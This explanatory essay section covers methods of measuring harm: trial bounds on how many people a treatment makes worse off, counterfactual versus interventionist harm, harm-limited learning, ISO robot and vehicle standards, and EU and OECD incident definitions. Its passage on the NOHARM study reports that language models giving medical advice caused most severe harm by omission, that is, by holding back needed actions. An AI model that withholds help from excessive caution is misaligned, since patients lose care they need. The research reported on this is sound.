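Adding harms across people also raises a puzzle from Alastair Norcross. He claims that most people think one early death is worse than five million moderate headaches, and that the headaches are worse than giving five million people a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people happily drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. Yet a poisonous gas that gives everyone in a city of five million the same small risk seems worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues explain this circular ranking by probability weighting.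 People treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't justify giving less weight to the deaths from driving, since both risks would cause five deaths on average.

The last addition penalises policies that concentrate harm on particular groups. The designers list groups that a policy should not single out, such as an ethnic group, a neighbourhood or even one person. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β, the policy's total goes up by a penalty α. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a city of 100,000, an average of 0.01. If they all live in one listed neighbourhood of 5,000, the average there is 0.2. With β = 0.1, the penalty applies. It would not apply if the same harm were spread evenly across the city.

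A large α guarantees that the program chooses a policy that keeps every listed group's average harm within the threshold, if one is available. It does not protect unlisted groups or groups whose average harm is just under the threshold. If every available policy puts some listed group over the threshold, each total goes up by α and the program again chooses by the plain sum.

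## Estimating harm when each person shows only one outcome

With a causal model, a program can calculate how many patients a treatment kills who would otherwise have lived. Hospitals and platforms seldom have a model reliable enough for this. They have randomized trials, which assign each person to either the new option or the old one and so show only one of that person's two possible outcomes. A larger trial does not solve this, because it still shows only one outcome for each added person.

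### What a trial leaves open

Suppose that 50% of patients recover with an old treatment and 80% with a new one, and that the trial is large enough to make both figures exact. There are four types of patient: those who would recover with both treatments, only with the new one, only with the old one, or with neither. The new treatment harms the patients who would recover only with the old one. Here are three mixes of patients that fit the trial.

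| Out of 100 patients | Mix A | Mix B | Mix C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover with either treatment | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Recover only with the new one | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Recover only with the old one | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Recover with neither | 20 | 10 | 0 |

In every mix, 50 patients recover with the old treatment and 80 with the new one. If the old option is no treatment, mixes A and B correspond to the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compared. The researchers could tell those treatments apart only because they assumed a causal model.

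Giving the same patient both options in turn sometimes helps to estimate harm. Maria could take the migraine drug in March and skip it in April, but her migraines may differ between the two months for other reasons. Nobody can run such a test when the outcome is death.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out exactly how much a trial can reveal. Let p be the success rate with the old option, q the success rate with the new one, and h the share made worse off. The old option's successes are the people who succeed either way and the people who succeed only with the old option, so p − h of them succeed either way. By the same reasoning, (1 − q) − h fail either way, and q − p + h succeed only with the new option. None of these shares can be negative, so

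max(0, p − q) ≤ h ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

If the success rate is 50% without a change (p = 0.5) and 80% with it (q = 0.8), the share of people made worse off, h, lies between 0 and 20%. These bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data equally well. If the click rate on a website is 50% under both the old design and the new one, h can be anything from 0 to 50%, which is why Kallus writes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

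The two bounds meet only in extreme cases. If everybody dies of a disease without treatment, then p = 0 and h = 0, because the treatment cannot have killed anyone who would have lived without it. If everybody recovers with the old treatment, then h = 1 − q, because each failure of the new one is a harm. Kallus proves that the data determine h only when people with the same recorded characteristics all have the same outcome under at least one of the options.

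### Splitting people into groups

Records about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose doctors can use them to sort the patients into two equally large groups. Recovery rises from 90% to 100% in the first group and from 10% to 60% in the second, so the overall rates are still 50% and 80%. Everyone in the first group recovers with the new treatment, so it harms nobody there. In the second group, only 10% would have recovered with the old treatment, so the new one harms at most 10%. Averaging the two upper bounds shows that the new treatment harms at most 5% of all patients, a quarter of the earlier upper bound.

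Other splits raise the lower bound. Suppose that recovery falls from 90% to 60% in one fifth of the patients and rises from 40% to 85% in the rest, which again gives 50% and 80% overall. Then at least 30% of the smaller group, or 6% of all patients, must be worse off. The upper bound stays at 20%.

In this case doctors can keep the smaller group on the old treatment, which lowers the range from 6–20% to 0–12%. The lower bound is now zero because the data are compatible with a policy harming nobody whenever it gives each group the option that works better for that group on average. But the data can't rule out harm either, except in the extreme cases above.

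The remaining uncertainty about h matters more when a program gives more weight to harm. For an outcome scored 1 or 0, h is also the expected harm, so with a harm aversion of λ, the new treatment's advantage over the old one is 0.3 − λh. Before any split, h could be as high as 0.2, so a program with λ below 1.5 should choose the new treatment whatever the true value of h. After the first split, h is at most 0.05, and the same holds for any λ below 6. With a higher λ, the right choice depends on the exact value of h, which the trial cannot show.

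Researchers often narrow the range further by assuming that patients who do well with one treatment tend to do well with the other. This is plausible when general health affects recovery. In the original example, h can reach 20% only if everyone for whom the new treatment fails would have recovered with the old one. If recovery with one treatment makes recovery with the other no less likely, h is at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. But no trial can test the assumption, and an allergy that affects healthy patients most would make it false.

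### A trial of job counselling

Kallus applied the bounds to data from a French experiment. According to *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (2024), the experiment randomly assigned 43,977 job seekers in 216 local employment offices to the standard service, an offer of intensive counselling from the public employment service, or an offer of such counselling from a private provider. Kallus counted finding work within six months as success.

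He imagined a policymaker who wants to replace private counselling with public counselling. The average effect of this change is slightly positive, and success rates alone give a lower bound of zero on the share of people made worse off. When he also used what the researchers knew about the job seekers beforehand, the lower bound and the lower end of its confidence interval both rose above zero. The same happened for a change from the standard service to either kind of counselling. Each of the three changes must therefore have left some people without work who would otherwise have found it.

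This conclusion holds even if the method of identifying who is worse off is imperfect. If success falls by three percentage points in some group, at least 3% of that group are worse off, however the group was chosen. If the software misjudges who is worse off, the estimate is a less informative lower bound, but it is still valid as long as the chance of getting each option is known, as it is in a randomised trial.

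The result is still fairly weak. It proves that some harm occurred, but the background information did not narrow the bounds much. It also concerns the offer of counselling rather than the counselling itself, since only 32% of those offered the public programme and 43% of those offered the private one enrolled. The bounds also assume that the group one person is assigned to doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. This may be false here, because a job seeker who gets extra help may take a job that another would have got.

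### Whether the share made worse off should guide decisions

Statisticians disagree about whether a quantity that nobody can measure exactly should influence treatment. Mueller and Pearl think it should, and so do Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang. As Sawant and Stensrud explain in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Ben-Michael and his co-authors assign a gain to each person a treatment helps and a loss, at least as large, to each person it harms. If w is the loss divided by the gain, a doctor should switch to the new treatment when

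share helped − w × share harmed ≥ 0

For a yes/no outcome, this is the harm-averse rule from the previous section with w = 1 + λ, so a doctor needs to know more than the average effect only when w is above 1.

Dawid and Senn reject the use of counterfactuals in such decisions, and Sarvet and Stensrud propose a definition of harm that avoids them. Under this definition, called interventionist harm, a treatment harms a group if the group's expected utility is lower with it than with standard care. In the split where recovery fell from 90% to 60% in a fifth of the patients, the new treatment is harmful for that fifth but not for patients as a whole. A trial can establish both facts without assuming who would have recovered anyway.

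The interventionist view suits a patient who cares only about surviving and doesn't know which type she is, because she has no reason to look beyond her overall chance of survival. But a platform that changes its design decides for millions of users at once. If half of them lose as much as the other half gain, the average effect is zero, and the losers can reasonably object that this average hides their losses. Interventionist harm can detect these losses only if the losers share some recorded characteristic.

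In "Russian roulette" (2025), Gelman and Mikhaeil argue that if utilities depend on counterfactuals, we need to treat a person's potential outcomes as random instead of fixed. For example, a captive has to fire one of two revolvers at himself, each with one bullet in six chambers. If the position of each bullet is already fixed, switching from the first gun to the second saves him with probability 1/6 × 5/6, or about 14%, and kills him with the same probability. With w above 1, the switch counts as bad. But switching from the second gun to the first counts as equally bad, although the two guns are equally dangerous. If we instead say that he has a one-in-six risk with either gun, the switch harms nobody.

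The revolver example is a good objection when chance decides the outcome after the choice. It is less convincing for an allergy, which a patient has before she takes anything. Replacing a harmless drug with one that kills allergic patients does exchange one set of deaths for another, even if nobody can yet tell who is in which set. Most medical outcomes probably depend on both chance and traits that patients already have, and success rates do not show how much each contributes.

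### Three tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud object to counting the people harmed even when chance plays no troubling role. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill, and rank six possible outcomes from worst to best:

1. death within a year
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
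5. a cure with side effects
6. a cure without side effects

The rank also serves as the utility. The rates below are hypothetical.

| Option | Results | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get strongly resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get weakly resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

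A first trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. The antibiotics cure half the patients, who are better off because their best possible outcome without treatment was latent tuberculosis. The other half develop resistant tuberculosis and are worse off, except for any who would have died untreated. These exceptions make up at most one sixth of all patients, so strong antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of the patients and help the rest. A doctor who switches treatments whenever at least as many people gain as lose will prescribe them.

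A second trial compares weak antibiotics with strong ones. Half of the patients would have got strongly resistant tuberculosis, and all of these patients do better on weak antibiotics. Weak antibiotics therefore help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and the doctor switches again.

But if she compares weak antibiotics with no treatment, she finds that they harm at least two thirds of the patients. Five sixths end up with weakly resistant tuberculosis. Without treatment, they would have had the latent form, except for those who would have died, who make up at most one sixth of all patients. So she approved both switches that led to weak antibiotics, but under the same rule she should reject weak antibiotics in favour of no treatment.

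The previous section's example of three treatments that rank in a circle specified every patient's result under every option. Here the trial results alone imply the circle, whatever the mix of patient types, except in extreme cases where a comparison is an exact tie. None of the switches raises expected utility, so by the interventionist definition no option is harmful relative to another.

Raising w does not fix the problems with this count. In each of the first two trials, the share helped could be anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3, so the verdict is uncertain when w is between 1 and 2. If w is above 2, the rule rejects both switches. The rule also gives the same weight to a patient who goes from latent to resistant tuberculosis as to one who loses a cure.

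### Measures that weigh the size of the loss

Sawant and Stensrud attribute the circle to this neglect of magnitude, but they conclude more broadly that the conventional notion of counterfactual harm is inadequate for decisions whenever outcomes have more than two levels. That conclusion is justified for the share of people made worse off, but the expected harm that Richens and colleagues use depends on the size of each loss.

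In the tuberculosis example, a patient harmed by strong antibiotics falls two ranks from latent tuberculosis, while one harmed by weak antibiotics falls one rank. Multiplying each loss by the share of patients who suffer it gives the following ranges.

| Compared with no treatment | Share made worse off | Loss for each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
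| Weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1 | 0.67 to 0.83 |

Weak antibiotics harm more people, but they may well do less harm in total. The trials do not show which drug has the higher expected harm.

A harm-averse program that weighs the size of losses also cannot have circular preferences. Suppose it approves a switch only if the average gain minus λ times the expected harm is at least zero, and it has approved switches from A to B and from B to C. The average gain from switching directly from A to C is the sum of the average gains from the two steps. No patient can lose more from the direct switch than she loses in total over the two steps, so the expected harm of the direct switch is at most the sum of the expected harms of the two steps. The program will therefore approve the direct switch as well.

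Such a program depends on where it starts. All three tuberculosis options have the same average and each switch harms somebody, so with any positive λ the program keeps whichever option it already has. Two clinics with identical evidence could keep giving different treatments. Someone who thinks changing a patient's treatment requires more justification than continuing it will accept this, but a defender of interventionist harm will see it as a bias towards the status quo.

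The other part of the objection applies to both measures. Expected harm depends on how each patient's two outcomes are paired, which no trial reveals, so the table can give only ranges. Sawant and Stensrud add that narrowing the ranges with patient records works less well for outcomes with many levels than for yes/no outcomes.

Interventionist harm avoids the pairing problem, but someone still has to choose the utilities. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the expected utilities are about 4.2 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, they are about 6.7, 5 and 5.8, which reverses the order of the treatments. Both scales preserve the ranking of outcomes, and any order of the three treatments is possible under some scale that does so. A doctor who disagrees with the verdict can therefore dispute the utilities.

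### Programs that learn under a harm limit

Some recent methods try to limit counterfactual harm despite the missing data, usually by adding an assumption. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* does so for programs that learn a policy over many steps. In a small example that shows why one might want a limit, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Always operating gives a total outcome of 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Operating only at the first decision lowers the total to 29 but halves the harm rate.

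The method first estimates the harm rate of each action for patients in a given condition and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome. It then learns from the adjusted outcomes in the usual way, by repeatedly estimating the long-run value of each action. A designer can instead set a ceiling on total harm, which is equivalent to choosing a suitable β.

To estimate the harm rate, the method assumes that a patient's outcomes under the two actions follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of ρ. If action a has an average outcome of r and a standard deviation of s, and the reference action has r′ and s′, then

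harm rate = Φ((r′ − r) / √(s² + s′² − 2ρss′))

where Φ is the standard normal probability used earlier. Suppose that a new drug combination is one point better on average and that both standard deviations are one point. The harm rate is 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and about 1% if ρ is 0.9. Data can supply every other quantity in the formula but not ρ, so the paper recommends repeating the analysis with several values.

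Its largest test used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. The table shows the harm-averse policy with β = 5.

| Assumed correlation ρ | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.11 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5.09 | 11% |
| 1 | 5.25 | 11% |

The policy therefore lowers the average outcome by roughly 15% to remove well over half of the estimated harm. These results probably understate the uncertainty, even though they look stable. The policy that ignores harm has a reported harm rate of 27% at every value of ρ, although the formula makes the rate depend on ρ. This suggests that the evaluation used a single value of ρ and that ρ varied only during learning.

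An auditor cannot recover the missing correlation by watching what a trained system does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers AI systems that correctly predict the results of each available decision. Even for these systems, an auditor who observes the decisions and their results can only narrow down how much harm the system's internal model predicts, because different internal models can lead to the same behaviour.

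### Machines that advise people

Harm can be easier to estimate when the system restricts what a person may do. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies programs that require a person to choose from a shortlist of answers. A radiologist, for example, might have to pick one of three diagnoses. Such lists improve average accuracy, but they harm a person's performance whenever she gets a case wrong that she would have got right alone.

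If the right diagnosis is missing from the program's shortlist, the radiologist is certain to fail, so we know her outcome with the program even if she read the scan without it. Suppose she reads 100 scans unaided and gets 70 right, and that the shortlists would have left out the right diagnosis for 8 scans, 3 of which she had read correctly. The program would have harmed her performance on those 3. To conclude that it would have harmed her performance on no others, we have to assume that a shortlist containing the right diagnosis never turns a correct reading into a mistake.

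Straitouri and colleagues let the user set a maximum harm rate. They then use conformal risk control to choose shortlists that keep the average rate below it. This statistical method uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on average error. On predictions from two studies with human participants, the researchers found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Longer lists leave out the right answer less often but give less guidance.

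*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that runs a trial of a diagnostic program and then updates it. Repeating the trial after every update is rarely feasible, so the paper uses the old trial to bound the average outcome with the new version. That average is an interventionist quantity, and it does not show how many patients the update would make worse off.

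The method still relies mainly on an assumption about individuals, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a patient than an incorrect one. It also assumes that doctors rely more on a program that performs well for similar patients, which helps when the program is right and hurts when it is wrong. If the new version correctly detects a pneumonia that the old one missed, the patient should do at least as well as similar patients did with the old version. Where no assumption applies, the method uses the best and worst possible outcomes.

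The old trial can show that the main assumption is false. If patients do worse on average with a program that diagnosed them correctly than with one that diagnosed them incorrectly, some correct predictions must have harmed patients. Passing this test does not prove the assumption, because larger benefits to some patients may hide harm to others.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues simulated judges and defendants using data from an experiment on bail decisions. The program warns a judge that a defendant may miss the hearing. Outcomes run from 0 to 1. In one test, the new version sent warnings for 80% of defendants and the old one for 28%. The method put the average outcome between 0.43 and 0.76, and the true value in the simulation was 0.73. An earlier method without the assumption about correct predictions gave a range more than twice as wide. For a retrained program that sent fewer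 warnings, the range was 0.62 to 0.74.

The method works best when somebody eventually learns the correct answer for everyone in the trial, as a hospital often does when a patient's diagnosis becomes clear. In the bail example, the correct answer is whether the defendant would miss the hearing if released without bail, which a court cannot observe for anyone it does not release this way. The simulation filled in these answers. When Zhang and colleagues hid them in another test, the range widened from 0.14 to 0.20 but still contained the true value.

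## Scoring harm by type of injury and severity class

Engineers, clinicians and regulators usually list the losses that count as harm and give each a severity class, which is a rank on a published scale. They seldom try to estimate what would otherwise have happened to each person. Using a list avoids many disputes about baselines, because people agree on the baseline for most of the listed losses. If a robot arm breaks a healthy worker's wrist, nobody doubts that she would have been better off without the blow.

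### Pain limits for robots that work beside people

Most industrial robots work behind fences, but collaborative robots share a space with people, and some rely on power and force limiting. The safety consultancy IBF Solutions explains that robots that use this method usually have no fence and may touch a worker, so they must be too weak or too slow to hurt anyone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for such contact in 2016, in the specification ISO/TS 15066. Its guiding idea, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, is that accidental contact must not cause pain or injury.

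Researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people to find out where pain begins, aiming to set force and pressure limits for 29 areas of the body. An engineer can then work out where a robot could touch someone, measure the force and pressure there, and compare them with the limits for that part of the body. Suppose the limit for the forearm is 150 newtons (an invented figure) and the gripper presses with 180. The robot fails, so the engineer has to slow it down or change the gripper. A separate ISO document from 2023, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, specifies how to take the measurements, so a second auditor should get much the same result.

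The data behind the limits are still improving. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the Mainz researchers pressed a small plunger slowly against the skin, which is more like being trapped than being hit. Researchers derived limits for impacts from these results, and later projects used a pendulum to strike people's forearms. ISO began work in June 2025 on a successor to the 2016 specification, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*. The Robot Report describes how ISO has moved the requirements for collaborative robots into the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots.

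The limits cover only the physical effects of contact, so a robot can still pass even if a worker spends every shift tense because its arm keeps swinging past her face.

### Classifying a headlight failure

Engineers can't make a car that could never hurt anyone, so they rank its possible failures by how dangerous they would be. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, uses three scales to rank them. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* and Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* describe the classes on each scale, and the percentages below come from guidance in the standard's annex.

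| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% can |
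| 4 | | Over 10% of operating time | |

The severity classes refer to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (practically unsurvivable). Class S3, for instance, applies when the chance of an injury at level 5 or 6 is above 10%.

The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of a car whose lights go out on a winding country road at night. The car could easily leave the road at speed and hit a tree, so the severity is S3. If cars of this type spend 4% of their operating time on such roads in the dark, the exposure is E3. If 85 of 100 drivers in a simulator stop safely, the controllability is C3, because that is fewer than 90%.

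A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). If none of the classes is 0, the level depends only on the sum of their numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and a lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Here the total is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so the level is C.

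The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the headlights must not all fail while the car is moving in the dark". This goal also covers failures on well-lit city streets, where the classes might be S1, E4 and C1, for a total of 6. As Jama Software explains, a goal takes the highest level of any event it covers, so this one stays at C. The level determines how rigorously the company must design and test the lighting system.

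The result can depend on a few drivers. If 92 of the 100 had stopped safely, the controllability would have been C2 and the level would have been B. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) provides a method and example results to help companies reach similar ratings, but it covers only collisions involving systems that control a vehicle's motion.

An ASIL indicates how much effort the company must put into preventing a failure, not the expected harm. Exposure is the share of time a car spends in the dangerous situation, so the calculation doesn't include the chance that the lights fail. The standard also covers only malfunctions. The driverless car that steered Bob into a fence worked as its makers intended, so this method would not have classified his injury.

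### Serious incidents and significant harm in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, uses a list of losses to decide which events companies must report. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
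- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk systems will have to report these incidents to national authorities. The Commission published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime. Such a fault counts as serious only if it leads to one of the listed losses.

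Reporting was due to start in August 2026, but amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed it. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and law enforcement. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the same dates for the classification rules on which the reporting duty depends.

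The reporting deadlines also rank losses, though not simply by severity. For the most capable general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. Infrastructure probably comes first because a failure can spread quickly, so the shorter deadline doesn't necessarily mean that the law treats a power cut as worse than a death.

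"Significant harm" appears in a different part of the Act. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulation or deception, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices cover physical, psychological and financial harm but include no numerical scale. Authorities have to judge each case by factors such as how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the people affected are. This is more flexible than a list of injuries, but two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same system.

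### How the OECD separates incidents from hazards

The definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cover more events than the Act's reporting duty. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses. The listed harms resemble those in the Act, but an ordinary incident need not be serious. The paper counts psychological harm as harm to health and financial loss as harm to property.

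Suppose a hospital program mistakes a patient's heart attack for indigestion. The classification depends on what happens next.

| What happens next | OECD | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse notices at once | Serious hazard | Not a serious incident |
| The patient spends an extra hour in pain but recovers fully | Incident | Serious incident only if the harm to health counts as serious |
| The delay kills the patient | Serious incident | Serious incident |

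The OECD's definition of a serious incident covers only serious violations of rights, while the Act's covers any breach of the relevant obligations.

Neither definition specifies a baseline. If the patient would have died even with immediate treatment, someone still has to decide whether the program's mistake "led to" his death. A list of harms specifies which kinds of loss count, but it doesn't determine whether the mistake caused the loss in cases like this.

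### How physicians graded medical advice from language models

Harm is harder to score in medicine than in robot safety because the patient is already ill, so doing nothing can also hurt her. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) therefore grades both what a language model recommends and what it leaves out. The study used 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Eight language models generated possible actions, both good and bad, which physicians condensed into 4,249 options.

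Three physicians, including at least two specialists for each case, then rated every option independently. Their nine-point scale combined a standard method for judging whether a treatment is appropriate with the World Health Organization's definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Doing it could cause severe, moderate or mild harm |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain |
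| 7, 8, 9 | Leaving it out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm |

For a simple urinary infection, ordering a urine test is appropriate and prescribing opioids for the pain is not. A model that skips the test makes an error of omission, and one that recommends opioids makes an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all the raters graded it severe. If two physicians rate the test 9 and the third rates it 8, omitting the test is a moderate error.

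The first version of the study tested 31 models. The worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of severe errors. A 2026 revision tested newer systems and added altered descriptions of each case. The rate of severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and over 80% of severe errors were omissions. A reference program that always recommended doing nothing had a rate of 37%. These figures describe potential harm in a selected set of cases, and Wu and colleagues caution against reading them as rates of injury to real patients.

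The list of options accounts for part of the high share of omissions. In the first version, a program that picked options at random made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission, though the language models' share was still clearly higher. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores harm from omission and commission separately, also found more harm from omission in all six models it tested. Opus, one of the six models, was the grader and had the lowest omission score, so the comparison between models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

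How much omissions matter depends on the baseline. Richens and colleagues' worked examples use no treatment as the default action, so a program that recommends nothing causes no harm. Wu and colleagues in effect compare each answer with the care that specialists would give, so doing nothing counts as very harmful. The baseline also affects how developers should make models safer. In the first version, the models with the best safety scores were moderately restrained in recommending actions of uncertain value. GPT-5 was among the more restrained models, and prompting it to recommend more improved its safety score.

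### Strengths and gaps of severity classes

The best argument for severity classes is that different people can apply them and get similar results. In Wu and colleagues' study, the raters agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options. But the study counted ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, although they mean that omitting the action could cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that physicians agreed about what to do than that they agreed about how bad a mistake would be. Under a stricter test, which allowed only one rater to differ by only one point, agreement was still 84%. Agreement might be lower for ordinary cases, since the study excluded any case that a specialist reviewer rejected.

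A harm score counts only the types of harm on its list. Wu and colleagues told raters to consider only medical harm, so a needless scan that costs a patient $2,000 but doesn't endanger her adds nothing to the harm count. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) extends the list for medical answers to psychological, economic and autonomy harm, and uses a panel of language models in place of physicians. A longer list captures more of what matters to patients, but the added harms are harder to grade. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's account of its definitions, acknowledges that reputational and psychological harm are difficult to quantify.

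Severity classes, like the steps on a life-satisfaction scale, may be unequally spaced, so combining them requires a judgement about how much worse one loss is than another. The ASIL table contains such a judgement, because S2 with E4 gives the same total as S3 with E3. A failure that would cause severe but survivable injuries in a situation that takes up 20% of driving time therefore gets the same level as one that would cause fatal injuries in a situation that takes up 4%.

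Wu and colleagues state their weights. In the revised version, a mild harm counts as 1, a moderate harm as 8 and a severe harm as 24. Four moderate errors (32) are therefore worse than one severe error (24), but if a moderate error counted as 5, four of them (20) would be less bad than one severe error. The researchers chose these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the models. This stability is not evidence that a severe harm is three times as bad as a moderate one, whereas QALY weights at least reflect the public's trade-offs.

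Severe errors can be measured by their total number or by the share of cases with at least one, and the choice can change which system looks worse. In the first version, the two worst models made about 40 severe errors across the 100 cases, more than the 29 made by the program that recommended nothing. But the models' errors fell in fewer cases, so the program that recommended nothing had a larger share of cases with at least one severe error than any model. Wu and colleagues rely on this share when they conclude that inaction was the most harmful option.

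Thresholds create a similar problem for small harms that add up. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes a single system and a single event. They cite pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that raised prices by reacting to one another, without any agreement between the sellers. No driver suffers serious harm from paying a little more for petrol, even if drivers together lose millions. Perset and Aranda partly allow for this by including a "series of events" in their definition and noting that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, but they don't specify how many are needed.

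Finally, most of these methods ignore benefits. Suppose an automatic braking system prevents 40 deaths a year and causes one by braking when the road is clear. An ISO 26262 analysis classifies the false braking but does not count the 40 deaths prevented. A regulator who compared hospital programs by their serious incidents alone would favour one that doctors hardly used. Wu and colleagues' study partly avoids this problem by counting a missed benefit as a harm of omission, but this works only where specialists can agree on what the patient should have received.

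## Scoring help and harm by what people remain able to do

Some robotics researchers score an action by its effect on what a person can do afterwards. Opening a door for someone counts as help because she can now go through it, whether or not she wants to. This method doesn't need a list of possible losses, as a severity scale does, or a way to find out what is good for a person, as a welfare measure does.

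*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never thought about when they might need it. They would also rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and imprisoned. In each case, they prefer the situation in which they can do more.

### Empowerment as a count of reachable situations

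In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this ability, called empowerment. They described it informally as "how much control or influence" an agent has, according to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025). Formally, it is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about her later situation:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

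A is a sequence of actions over a chosen number of steps, and S is the situation at the end. H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(A; S), the mutual information, is how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about S. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do rather than what she is likely to do.

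If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations they can reach. Suppose Ruth, who has trouble walking, can get to 2 rooms of a building, and a robot opens a heavy door that leads to 6 more. Her empowerment rises from log₂ 2 = 1 bit to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A second door into the same 6 rooms would add nothing. For someone who could already reach 64 rooms, 6 new ones would add only 0.13 bits. Because of the logarithm, the same number of new options scores higher for people who have few to begin with.

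Unreliable control lowers the score. If Ruth's wheelchair can take her to either of two rooms but goes to the wrong one 10% of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If it goes to the wrong one half the time, her steering has no effect on where she ends up, and her empowerment is 0.

Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, and most serious injuries reduce empowerment. But if a migraine leaves Maria in pain and still able to do everything she could do before, her empowerment is unchanged. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) does cite studies in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration. Empowerment could therefore be a proxy for one part of welfare, but a hedonist would want to measure the pain as well.

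### From Asimov's laws to a copilot

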